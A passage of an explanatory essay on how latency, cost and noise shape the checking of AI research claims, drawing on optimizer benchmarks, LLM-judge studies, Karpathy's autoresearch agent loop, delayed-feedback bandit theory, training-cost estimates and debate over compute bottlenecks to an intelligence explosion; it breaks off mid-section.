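# Speed, cost and noise in checking AI research claims

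## What grounding leaves out

A *check* is any procedure, such as a measurement, an experiment or a referee's report, whose result people use to accept or reject a research claim in artificial intelligence (AI). In an *outcome-grounded* check, a measured event or quantity determines the result, regardless of what anyone thinks of the claim. In a *judgment-grounded* check, the result is the opinion of a person or model that reads and assesses the work.

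Knowing a check's grounding means knowing what its result is based on, but not how long the result takes, what it costs or how much chance affects it. Two outcome-grounded checks can differ greatly in these respects. Training a small language model for five minutes can yield a usable measurement, while a diet trial can need more than six years, roughly 700,000 times as long.

### Checking a claim about an optimizer

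One example is the claim "this optimizer trains better models". An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside the network, during training to reduce its errors. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and researchers regularly announce rivals to it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) collected these announcements in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. In most of them, researchers claimed that the new optimizer would train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster.

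The usual check is a training run. The network starts with random parameters and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, while the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction errors. Researchers then measure the network's *validation loss*, its average prediction error on text it did not train on. This loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. In one tuning sequence that Wen and colleagues report, AdamW starts at a loss of 3.298, equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Two changes of settings bring the loss down to 3.263, or about 26 tokens, a difference typical of optimizer research.

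Wen and colleagues calculated each optimizer's speedup over AdamW by estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, then dividing that by the number the other optimizer used. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. Across ten such optimizers and models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, no speedup exceeded about 1.4, and at the largest size the best speedups were only about 1.1.

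That arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the optimizer, so the check is outcome-grounded. But someone could also check the same claim by asking an experienced researcher or a language model to read the paper and judge whether the method works. Grounding is therefore a property of the check rather than the claim, and one claim can have both kinds of check.

A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices in a training run, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the text, so two runs of the same optimizer with different seeds end at slightly different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed only in their seeds; the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Anyone who compares a single run of method A with a single run of method B assumes that a second run of A would end at the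 same loss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges never having tested this assumption and having reported differences "finer than our ruler could resolve".

### Latency, cost and noise

*Latency* is the time from starting a check to having a usable result. *Cost per check* is the compute, money and expert labour that one check uses. They are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but running parts of a check in parallel can reduce latency without reducing cost. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) benchmarked optimizers on nine training tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. The time limits range from a little over an hour to almost 27 hours per task, on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs). An optimizer that used its full allowance once on every task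 would take about 111 hours if the tasks ran one after another, or about 27 hours if they ran at the same time on nine such machines. Both approaches would use about 440 GPU-hours.

*Noise* is chance variation in a result when someone measures the same thing again. Averaging repeats reduces it slowly, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so it takes four runs to halve it. How much noise a researcher can tolerate depends on the *effect size*, the true difference between the two methods being compared. A standard deviation of 0.008 across seeds hardly matters if the true difference is 0.1, but it can hide a difference of 0.005.

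None of these quantities follows from grounding. The five-minute training run gives a fast outcome, while trials of disease prevention can be slow. Ruiz-Canela, Corella and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an Energy-Reduced Mediterranean Diet and Physical Activity*, tested whether eating less and exercising more, on top of a Mediterranean diet, prevents type 2 diabetes. Recruitment at 23 Spanish centres began in September 2013, the count of new cases ran to the end of 2022, and the result appeared in August 2025. The trial followed 4,746 people for a median of 6.6 years, and in the first year alone dietitians contacted each member of the intervention group three times a month. In the control group 349 people developed diabetes, compared with 280 in the intervention group, a relative reduction of 31%. The estimate was still quite noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 41%. The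 trial also involved some judgment, because a committee confirmed the diagnoses, although its members did not know who had received which treatment and the diagnostic criteria included fixed blood-sugar thresholds.

Judgments vary just as widely in how quickly and easily they can be obtained. A language model used to grade work, known as a *judge*, returns a score in seconds. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges grade 2,377 student essays several times each and collected more than 100,000 scorings, more than a panel of human graders could have supplied. Peer review takes weeks or months, referees often disagree, and their hours are scarce. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as now expensive, because AI systems produce papers much faster than referees can review them.

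### Why noise is not bias

*Bias* is a systematic gap between what a check measures and what the claim is about. Unlike noise, it remains when the check is repeated many times.

Sunkavalli's essay judges, for example, gave highly reproducible scores with only one or two calls per essay, but the scores were still inaccurate. Some judges were far harsher than others, by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and averaging more calls only measured each judge's own standard more precisely. Correcting the scores against essays that humans had already scored did help, and in the worst case it cut the share of students whom a judge wrongly failed at a given pass mark from 56% to 10%.

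A judge can also be consistent but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judge models that repeat their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring an answer because of its position on the page. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score for consistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agree with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time, and suggests that the choice of judge may be a bigger problem than any one judge's inconsistency.

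Measurements can be biased as well as judgments. Many of the large speedups in optimizer papers were based on honestly computed losses, but the researchers had tuned their own optimizer's settings and left AdamW with poor ones. Repeating those comparisons with new random seeds would have reproduced the inflated speedups. When Wen and colleagues took a widely used AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model and tuned only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment step), training sped up by as much as a factor of two. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that need tuning for a fair AdamW baseline.

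The length of the runs also introduces a bias. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the optimizer Muon did best with small and moderate amounts of text per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at larger amounts. Someone who tested only short runs would pick Muon every time, which would be the wrong choice for long training.

### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability into five conditions:

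1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the check's result correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Of Wei's criteria, only objective truth concerns grounding, and only loosely, because general agreement about what counts as good does not amount to a measured event. "Fast" sets a strict limit on latency. A five-minute training run would exceed it, which makes sense given Wei's interest in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task repeatedly and needs a reward for each attempt. "Scalable" is largely a matter of cost, because nobody can run ten thousand checks at once if each one needs a GPU cluster or a professor's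 time. "Continuous reward" means that the check returns a grade instead of a pass or fail. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a grade, but this requires more checks.

Wei's own example of a task that is hard to verify is a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli. The diet has a measurable outcome, but verification is slow because it would take years to find out whether the diet does people good.

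His fourth condition needs more care, because correlation with true quality runs noise and bias together. Suppose a solution has true quality q, and the check returns q + b + e, where b is a systematic error that stays the same each time the check assesses that solution and e is a chance error that changes with every repeat. If the three vary independently, the squared correlation between quality and the average of n repeats is

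Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(b) + Var(e)/n).

Repeats shrink the last term towards zero but do not change Var(b). A researcher therefore cannot tell from a low correlation whether to run more repeats or find a different check. If b is the same for every solution, its variance is zero and it drops out of the formula. Sunkavalli found this with judges whose correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, despite a 219-point spread in harshness. A uniform offset does not affect how essays are ranked, but it can change who passes.

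Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025), posted four months after Wei's post, gives a shorter list. For an AI system to practise a task, the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that some automated process can reward each attempt. "Efficient" covers both latency and cost. The list omits noise, though resetting is what makes repeats possible. More surprisingly, it also omits grounding. A language-model judge is an automated process that gives rewards, so a task with no measurable outcome can meet all three conditions.

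### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.) People judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether a clear metric improved, and his central example is loss in predicting internet text. They judge "normal science" on fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof constrain the answers. They can evaluate "conceptual" research, which includes philosophy and futurism, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith expects evaluation to get harder from the first category to the third. He places much of capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able, at the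 easy end and parts of alignment research at the hard end.

Whether a claim is checked against an outcome or a judgment does not determine its place on this scale. Futurism is at the hard end, even though a forecast about the year 2040 has a true answer that will eventually be known. Carlsmith acknowledges this, but he counts futurism as conceptual because the answer is not available when people have to evaluate the forecast. Futurism is hard to check because its latency is long relative to the *decision deadline*, the time by which someone must act on a claim whether or not anyone has checked it. At the easy end, some of the numbers are themselves judgments. Carlsmith's examples of numbers that alignment researchers can push up include measures of a model's helpfulness and honesty, and scores of that kind often come quickly and cheaply from human raters or judge models.

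So the ordering reflects how easy it is to get feedback, which depends partly on grounding. That is reasonable for Carlsmith's purpose, since he wants to know which research people can evaluate in time to automate it safely. It is less helpful for explaining why one field gets better feedback than another, because results that are hard to measure and results that are slow to arrive need different remedies.

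### Three claims to test

Latency, cost and noise are separate from grounding. The training run, the diet trial, the judge model and the referee show that both outcomes and judgments can be fast or slow. They don't show that all four combinations are equally common. If outcomes in AI research nearly always came quickly and cheaply, the distinction would be real but of little use.

Fast, cheap loss measurements explain much of the quick iteration in capabilities research. The mechanism would be *hill-climbing*, which means changing the method, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. Wei holds a broader version of this view, that the digital world has progressed so much faster than the physical one because iteration is faster there. The optimizer literature fits this view poorly. Optimizer researchers could measure their score quickly, yet for several years they announced twofold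 speedups that mostly shrank or vanished against a properly tuned AdamW. Validation loss is also a *proxy*, a quicker or cheaper measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, in this case what the finished model can do.

A slow or expensive outcome works almost like a judgment. If a result will arrive after the decision deadline, or costs more than anyone will pay, people have to go by opinion in the meantime, just as they would if no outcome existed. The difference is that a slow outcome, such as the result of a diet trial, does eventually arrive and can show that the people who acted on opinion were wrong.

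## Latency: how long a result takes to arrive

Extra machines let a researcher run more experiments at once, but they don't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another. If Tuesday's run follows up an unexpected result from Monday's, it can't start until Monday's run finishes, however many GPUs are idle. Latency therefore limits how often researchers can act on what they learn, in addition to the limit that cost puts on how many results they can get.

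A *round* is one experiment, or one batch of experiments, that someone designs after seeing the results of the previous round. The number of rounds in a project is

rounds = available time / latency.

Five-minute runs done one after another allow 576 rounds in two days, while two-month runs allow six in a year. A laboratory doing two-month runs on 96 computing clusters at once would also have 576 results after a year, but only six rounds in which to use them.

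Parallel runs can sometimes replace successive rounds. Suppose there are ten possible changes to a training method, and whether each one helps depends on which others are already in place. Testing them one at a time, and keeping or dropping each before testing the next, takes ten runs in ten rounds. Doing it in one round would require running all 1,024 combinations to be sure of including the one the step-by-step search would have reached. If the changes don't affect each other, ten parallel runs are enough.

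More hardware can also shorten a single run. With nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small chat models, a run takes eight times as long on one GPU as on eight. But this speedup has a limit, because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced.

Latency includes the time it takes to set up a run and think about its result. In SkyPilot's *Scaling autoresearch*, an account of an experiment with an AI agent, the agent needed about 30 seconds to edit the code, five minutes to train and another 30 seconds to read the result and plan. At that rate it could complete 480 rounds in two days, compared with 576 if training were the only step. For a person who thinks for an hour between runs, cutting the training time from five minutes to one would shorten the round from 65 minutes to 61. Very fast checks therefore help an automated researcher more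 than a human one.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy had tuned neural networks by hand for more than a decade. *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* quotes his description of the routine: he has an idea, implements it, checks whether the validation loss improves, and gets new ideas from the result. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI coding agent does this instead. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces the release post and describes the loop:

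1. A person writes a plain-text file of instructions for the agent.
2. The agent edits one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure.
3. The edited code trains a small language model for exactly five minutes.
4. A separate file, which the agent may not change, measures the validation loss in bits per byte.
5. If the loss went down, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

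*Bits per byte* is the total loss on the validation text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score independent of how a model splits text into tokens, so models with different vocabularies can be compared. The five-minute limit caps how long the agent waits for a result, whatever edit it makes.

The agent discards most of its edits. A chart that Karpathy published with the code shows that the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. When Red Hat (2026) ran the program on its own platform, the agent kept 29 of 198 edits and lowered the validation loss by 2.3%.

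The best-known result came from a longer search, in which the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. He had thought the code was already well tuned, but the agent found, among other things, that he had chosen poor settings for AdamW and had left one part of the network without regularization (a restraint on the size of its parameters).

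The 11% is a measured time. On nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, on a set of 22 tests. The agent had searched on a 12-layer model. With its changes in a 24-layer model, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. (Gains on a small model do not always carry over to a larger one, and some of the 20 changes may have looked good by chance.)

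### How 700 runs fitted into two days

Seven hundred runs in 48 hours is one every 4.1 minutes, which is faster than the public program can run. The program can complete at most 576 runs in that time, or about 480 counting the minute the agent takes each round.

The 700 runs came from a different set-up. Karpathy writes on the leaderboard that the changes came from a private version of autoresearch, and Tan reports that a larger version was already running on eight H100 GPUs when the public one came out. It had done 276 experiments by then and kept 29 changes. But eight GPUs alone do not explain the 700 runs. A 12-layer nanochat run takes about five minutes. If that is the time with all eight GPUs working together, the limit is again 576 runs in two days. Giving each GPU its own run would not raise that limit, because each run would then take about 40 minutes.

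So either the runs were somewhat shorter than five minutes, or Karpathy used more hardware, or the total includes runs that stopped early. The last is quite plausible, since around 210 of the 910 runs submitted by the agent in SkyPilot's experiment crashed or never left the queue. *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports 110 changes in 12 hours at an earlier stage of Karpathy's search, a slower rate of about nine an hour. Karpathy's leaderboard entry gives neither the length of the runs nor the number of GPUs, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

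The number of edits the agent tried at once matters because one round can include several experiments. The agent had about 700 chances to learn from a result if it tried one edit at a time, but fewer than 90 if it ran eight at a time.

### Sixteen GPUs instead of one

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented GPUs, tested how well parallel runs can replace successive rounds. It gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent ran 10 to 13 experiments per round, and each round took six minutes, so it had time for at most 80 rounds. The agent lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte. SkyPilot estimates that an agent with one GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same loss.

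The agent also searched differently with 16 GPUs. It tried six model widths in one wave, saw the trend, and chose a model twice as wide as the original. That change helped more than any single adjustment it had made before. With one GPU, it would have tried one width, looked at the result and perhaps moved on to something else.

The comparison with one GPU is weaker than it looks, because SkyPilot simulated the slower agent. The ninefold speed-up equals the ratio of experiments per hour, 90 to 10, as it would if the same experiments were replayed one after another. A real agent with one GPU would see each result before choosing the next experiment and could skip some of them. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that a serial agent can always imitate a parallel one by ignoring its results until the end of a batch, so it should never need more experiments. Even on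 SkyPilot's figures, the parallel search used 128 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for the serial one, to finish 64 hours sooner.

Later rounds were also less useful. The first 200 or so experiments produced about three quarters of the total improvement. In the last 200, the gain per experiment fell below 0.0001 bits per byte, and SkyPilot concluded that further progress would need new ideas about architecture or longer training runs.

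### The theory of delayed feedback

Learning theorists study late results with a simple model called the *bandit* problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among K options and sees only the result of the option it chose. Its *regret* after T choices is how much worse it did in total than if it had picked the single best option every time. With a delay of d, the result of each choice arrives d choices later, so the learner has to keep choosing without it.

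The harm from delay depends on whether old results still apply. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied two cases. In a *stochastic* problem, the results of each option always come from the same probability distribution, so a late result is as informative as a fresh one. The delay adds to the regret only because the learner makes choices while results are outstanding, and the added amount does not keep growing as the learner makes more choices.

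In an *adversarial* problem, the results can follow any sequence at all, including one that someone designed to mislead the learner. Here Joulani and colleagues run d + 1 copies of an ordinary learner and let them take turns. Each copy has its last result by the time its next turn comes, but it makes only one choice in every d + 1. If an ordinary learner has a regret of at most f(T) without delay, the copies together have at most

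(d + 1) × f(T / (d + 1)).

Regret typically grows with the square root of T, in which case a delay of d choices multiplies it by √(d + 1), so a delay of 99 choices makes it ten times as large. No method can do better in the worst case if the learner also sees the results the other options would have given. An adversary can hold the results constant for d + 1 choices and then change them, so that the information always arrives just as it goes out of date.

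A learner that sees only its own results can improve on the multiplied bound, though Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this was possible. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues explain in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) that the best achievable regret in the adversarial case is about √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. The delay adds to the regret here too, but the added term grows for as long as the learner continues. They contribute a single algorithm that comes close to the best possible regret in both cases without advance information about which case applies.

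With 10 options, 10,000 choices and a delay of 99, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the adversarial regret is about 316 without delay, 3,160 with the 2013 method and 1,310 under the newer bound. In the stochastic case, delay adds a penalty of roughly the number of outstanding results times the average gap between an option and the best one. If that gap is 0.1, the penalty is about 10. With a million choices, the stochastic penalty is still about 10, while the adversarial penalty under the newer bound grows from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

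Research on a fixed training set-up is close to the stochastic case, since the same code on the same data gives nearly the same loss next month. The stochastic result therefore suggests that latency does little lasting harm if the project is long enough to make the fixed penalty small. Two months of choosing blindly hardly matter over ten years, but they are a sixth of a one-year project. In the model, the learner can also start new experiments while it waits, which requires enough machines to run them. Regret counts every poor choice along the way, which makes sense when each choice is a patient's treatment. A researcher loses computing time on a failed training run, but mostly cares about how good the best method is at the end.

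### How few rounds are enough

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, studied something closer to a laboratory's situation. Their learner makes T trials but may look at the results only a few times. They had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and analyse each group before starting the next. With two options, stochastic results and M batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million trials, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

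| Batches | Power of T | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 6 | 32/63 | about 1,100 |
| A look after every trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

With two batches, the learner divides about 10,000 trials evenly between the options and then gives all the remaining trials to the one that did better. A longer first batch would waste more trials on the worse option, while a shorter one would make it more likely that the remaining trials go to the wrong option. Each additional batch lets the learner start with a smaller test and use more trials only if the options turn out to be close. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao et al., 2019) extended the result to any number of options.

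This is a serious objection to the idea that fast results drive progress. Six batches are almost as good as a million, and a laboratory whose runs take two months can complete six batches in a year. If research consisted of picking the best method from a short list, a laboratory with enough machines could tolerate very slow checks.

The result assumes that all the trials in a batch can run at once, so the shorter wait requires more spending. It also assumes that the list of options is complete before the first trial and that the options are independent of each other. Twenty changes that can each be on or off make 1,048,576 combinations, so a million trials could not test them all. A hill-climbing agent gets through the same twenty changes in twenty rounds because it assumes that a change that helped one version will probably help the next. It needs far fewer runs, but it can miss the best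 combination.

### When the list keeps growing

Research also produces new options along the way, and the batched result doesn't cover them. One of these led to the biggest step on nanochat's leaderboard between January and March 2026. Karpathy had tried several other training datasets, always with worse results, until a contributor found that Nvidia's ClimbMix worked better. That switch was the main reason training time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The 700 automated experiments that followed reduced it by 11%.

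People disagree about how much of what autoresearch does is invention. One commenter on Hacker News called it a reinvention of hyperparameter tuning, the search for good numerical settings. Karpathy replied that the agent learns as it goes and can rewrite the code in any way. Another commenter agreed that this was possible in theory but argued that Bayesian optimization, a standard tuning method, would have been much faster at finding most of the changes the agent actually made. When someone asked for changes that went beyond tuning, Karpathy pointed to a second search, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65 and included new pieces of architecture. But he had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, modded-nanogpt, so at least some of the changes again came from outside the loop.

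Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw the same pattern when it let agents compete to train a small GPT model efficiently, over roughly 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new methods and needed new human records to keep improving. Prime Intellect also compared the models' best attempts with the same number of hours, and then with the same number of experiments. The ranking hardly changed, so the better models were not ahead merely because they had run more experiments, although scores on this benchmark vary a lot.

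This evidence limits the case for speed. Low latency is most valuable when one result suggests the next idea, as in Karpathy's account of his own work, because parallel machines can't test an idea that nobody has had yet. But these agents spent most of their hundreds of rounds on tuning, where running more experiments in each round could have made many of the rounds unnecessary. Several of the best new ideas also came from other people's projects. Shorter runs would not have produced those ideas any sooner, though they do let someone find out sooner whether a borrowed idea works.

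### Working out what a late result is about

Delay also makes it harder to tell which choices led to a result. The theory mostly leaves out this problem, called *credit assignment*. In the model of Joulani and colleagues, each result comes with a label that identifies the choice it belongs to, but in research a late result often reflects many choices at once.

Pike-Burke and colleagues (2018) studied a version of this problem in which a learner sees only the sum of the results that arrive together, with no labels showing which choice produced which result. They found that delay still adds only a fixed penalty, provided the learner knows roughly how long the delays are. But their learner can work out an option's effect by choosing it many times, whereas a research team usually makes a given change once.

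Autoresearch avoids the problem by testing one edit per run, so every edit gets its own score. For the check on the larger model, however, Karpathy applied all 20 changes together, so the 11% is their combined effect. Some of the changes may have done nothing at that size, or even a little harm.

He could find out by leaving out one change at a time. Testing all 20 this way would take 100 minutes with five-minute runs, 36 hours with 1.8-hour runs, and more than three years with two-month runs, unless someone paid to do all 20 runs at once.

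The method also keeps changing while a slow check is running. Karpathy's agent found about ten improvements a day. At that rate, the result of a two-month run would apply to a version of the code that was 600 changes old, and some of its lessons would no longer hold. After SkyPilot's agent doubled the width of its model, it spent about 140 experiments readjusting settings it had already tuned for the narrower one. When nanochat moved to the ClimbMix data, its validation losses were no longer comparable with those of the three earlier record runs. A team can avoid this by freezing the method until the result arrives, but then it makes no other progress for two months.

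## Cost: what each check consumes

Testing Karpathy's 20 changes by leaving out one at a time takes 20 runs, and all 20 cost money even if they run in parallel.

### Compute, money and expert time

Compute is usually counted in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Money pays for chip rental, AI companies' fees for using their models, and staff. Expert time is the hours skilled people spend designing an experiment, writing its code and interpreting the result.

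Compute is the shortage that money relieves most directly, because anyone can rent chips by the hour, though not always immediately. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists Nvidia's H100 chips as sold out from February to April 2026 for customers without a contract, so a researcher without one could have had to wait even with enough money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices and a run on chips at cloud providers, driven partly by demand for Anthropic's models.

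Expert time is harder to buy. Hiring takes months, and a larger team spends more of its time coordinating. Spending on tools can help when the work is repetitive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes shared software for testing AI agents. Setting up a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could take one person a week without the software, and took hours with it. Money helps least with work that only a few people can do, such as refereeing a specialised proof.

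### How training cost grows

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Larger models also need more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice for getting a low loss from a given amount of compute, training takes about 120 × parameters² operations in total. A model 100 times larger therefore takes 10,000 times as much compute to train.

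The table below assumes each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's maximum. The price is $2.95 per H100-hour, the 28 November 2026 rate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 1.8×10^18 | 1.3 | $3.80 |
| 12.4 billion | 248 billion | 1.8×10^22 | about 13,000 | $38,000 |
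| 1.24 trillion | 24.8 trillion | 1.8×10^26 | about 130 million | $380 million |

These rough figures are based on the assumptions that chips work equally efficiently at every size and that each token passes through all the parameters, though many large models use only some of them for each token. The figures exclude failed runs, salaries and the extra computation for long passages of text. Companies often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with more training is cheaper to run afterwards.

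The price of renting an H100 varies by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a price list that was due for an update in October 2026, listed reserved H100s at $5.19 an hour in US regions. At these rates, the 12.4-billion-parameter run costs between $35,000 and $67,000.

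SemiAnalysis puts the average H100 price at $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Because training cost grows with the square of model size, the same money can train a model only about 1.5 times as large at the lower price.

The cost of the 20 leave-one-out tests rises steeply with model size. On Karpathy's 24-layer model, where a run takes 1.8 hours on eight H100s, all 20 would cost about $850. At 12.4 billion parameters they would cost about $760,000, and at 1.24 trillion, where one run would take 53 days on 100,000 chips, about $7.6 billion. Repeating the tests to average out noise would multiply these costs, so researchers test most ideas on small models and hope the results carry over.

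### A ceiling on the speed of research

Because of these costs, people disagree about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Research labour would become abundant, but the supply of chips would grow much more slowly. Some people expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Others expect the shortage of compute for experiments to stop it.

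Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the sceptics' case with a formula from economics. It is called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour, Y is the pace of progress in AI software, and α is the weight given to compute. K, L and Y all equal 1 today. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, extra labour always helps, but less and less. When ρ is negative, each input needs the other, much as a kitchen with one oven gains a lot from a second cook but almost nothing from a hundredth.

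With compute fixed at 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 / L^0.2)^(−5).

As labour grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves 0.5^(−5), which is 2^5, or 32. So even unlimited research labour could make progress only about 30 times faster. The approach to that ceiling is slow, as the speed-ups for other values of ρ show:

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
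|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no ceiling |

The research group Epoch AI based the sceptical argument on a figure from US manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4, which would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Published estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought argues that these values are too low for AI research, for several reasons:

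- Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers might reorganise in days.
- The estimates count additional workers, but AI researchers could also be smarter and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every employee as good as the best one would speed up progress sixfold.
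- Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, need little compute.

Forethought also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that the experiments that count are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is good evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, although growth in research staff over the same decade may have hidden a milder one.

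Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could matter a lot later. This estimate relies partly on Forethought's sense, from talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, that a ceiling below ten is implausible.

The figure of 30 is also sensitive to α, because the ceiling equals α^(1/ρ). Forethought treats α as the less important parameter and sets it at 0.5. But with ρ still at −0.2, an α of 0.4 raises the ceiling to 98 and an α of 0.6 lowers it to 13.

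### What researchers at AI companies expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each member of staff while compute grew at its usual rate. This would multiply research labour by 900. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

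The five interviewees guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. One expected ten years of progress in four or five years, and another expected 60 years of progress in three. With 900 times the labour and α = 0.5, the CES formula gives the same range for ρ from −1 to about −0.07. The interviews therefore support Forethought's view that compute would not stop an early speed-up, and the sceptics' view that 900 times the labour would produce far less than 900 times the progress. But there were only five interviewees, they came from the interviewers' own networks, and they were guessing about a situation none of them had seen, so their answers can't narrow ρ down much further.

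The researchers disagreed widely about how much running experiments at smaller scales would help. One thought that doing this wherever possible would speed up experiments by 5%, and another thought it would speed them up tenfold. They also explained that coding time mostly limits small experiments, while compute limits large ones. The training costs above fit this pattern. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one hour of coding costs as much as 26 runs of the 124-million-parameter model, but the 12.4-billion-parameter run costs as much as 380 hours of coding.

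Coding agents such as SkyPilot's have already removed much of the labour from small experiments, so compute now makes up a larger share of the cost.

### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research. They gathered 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and chip prices from rental rates.

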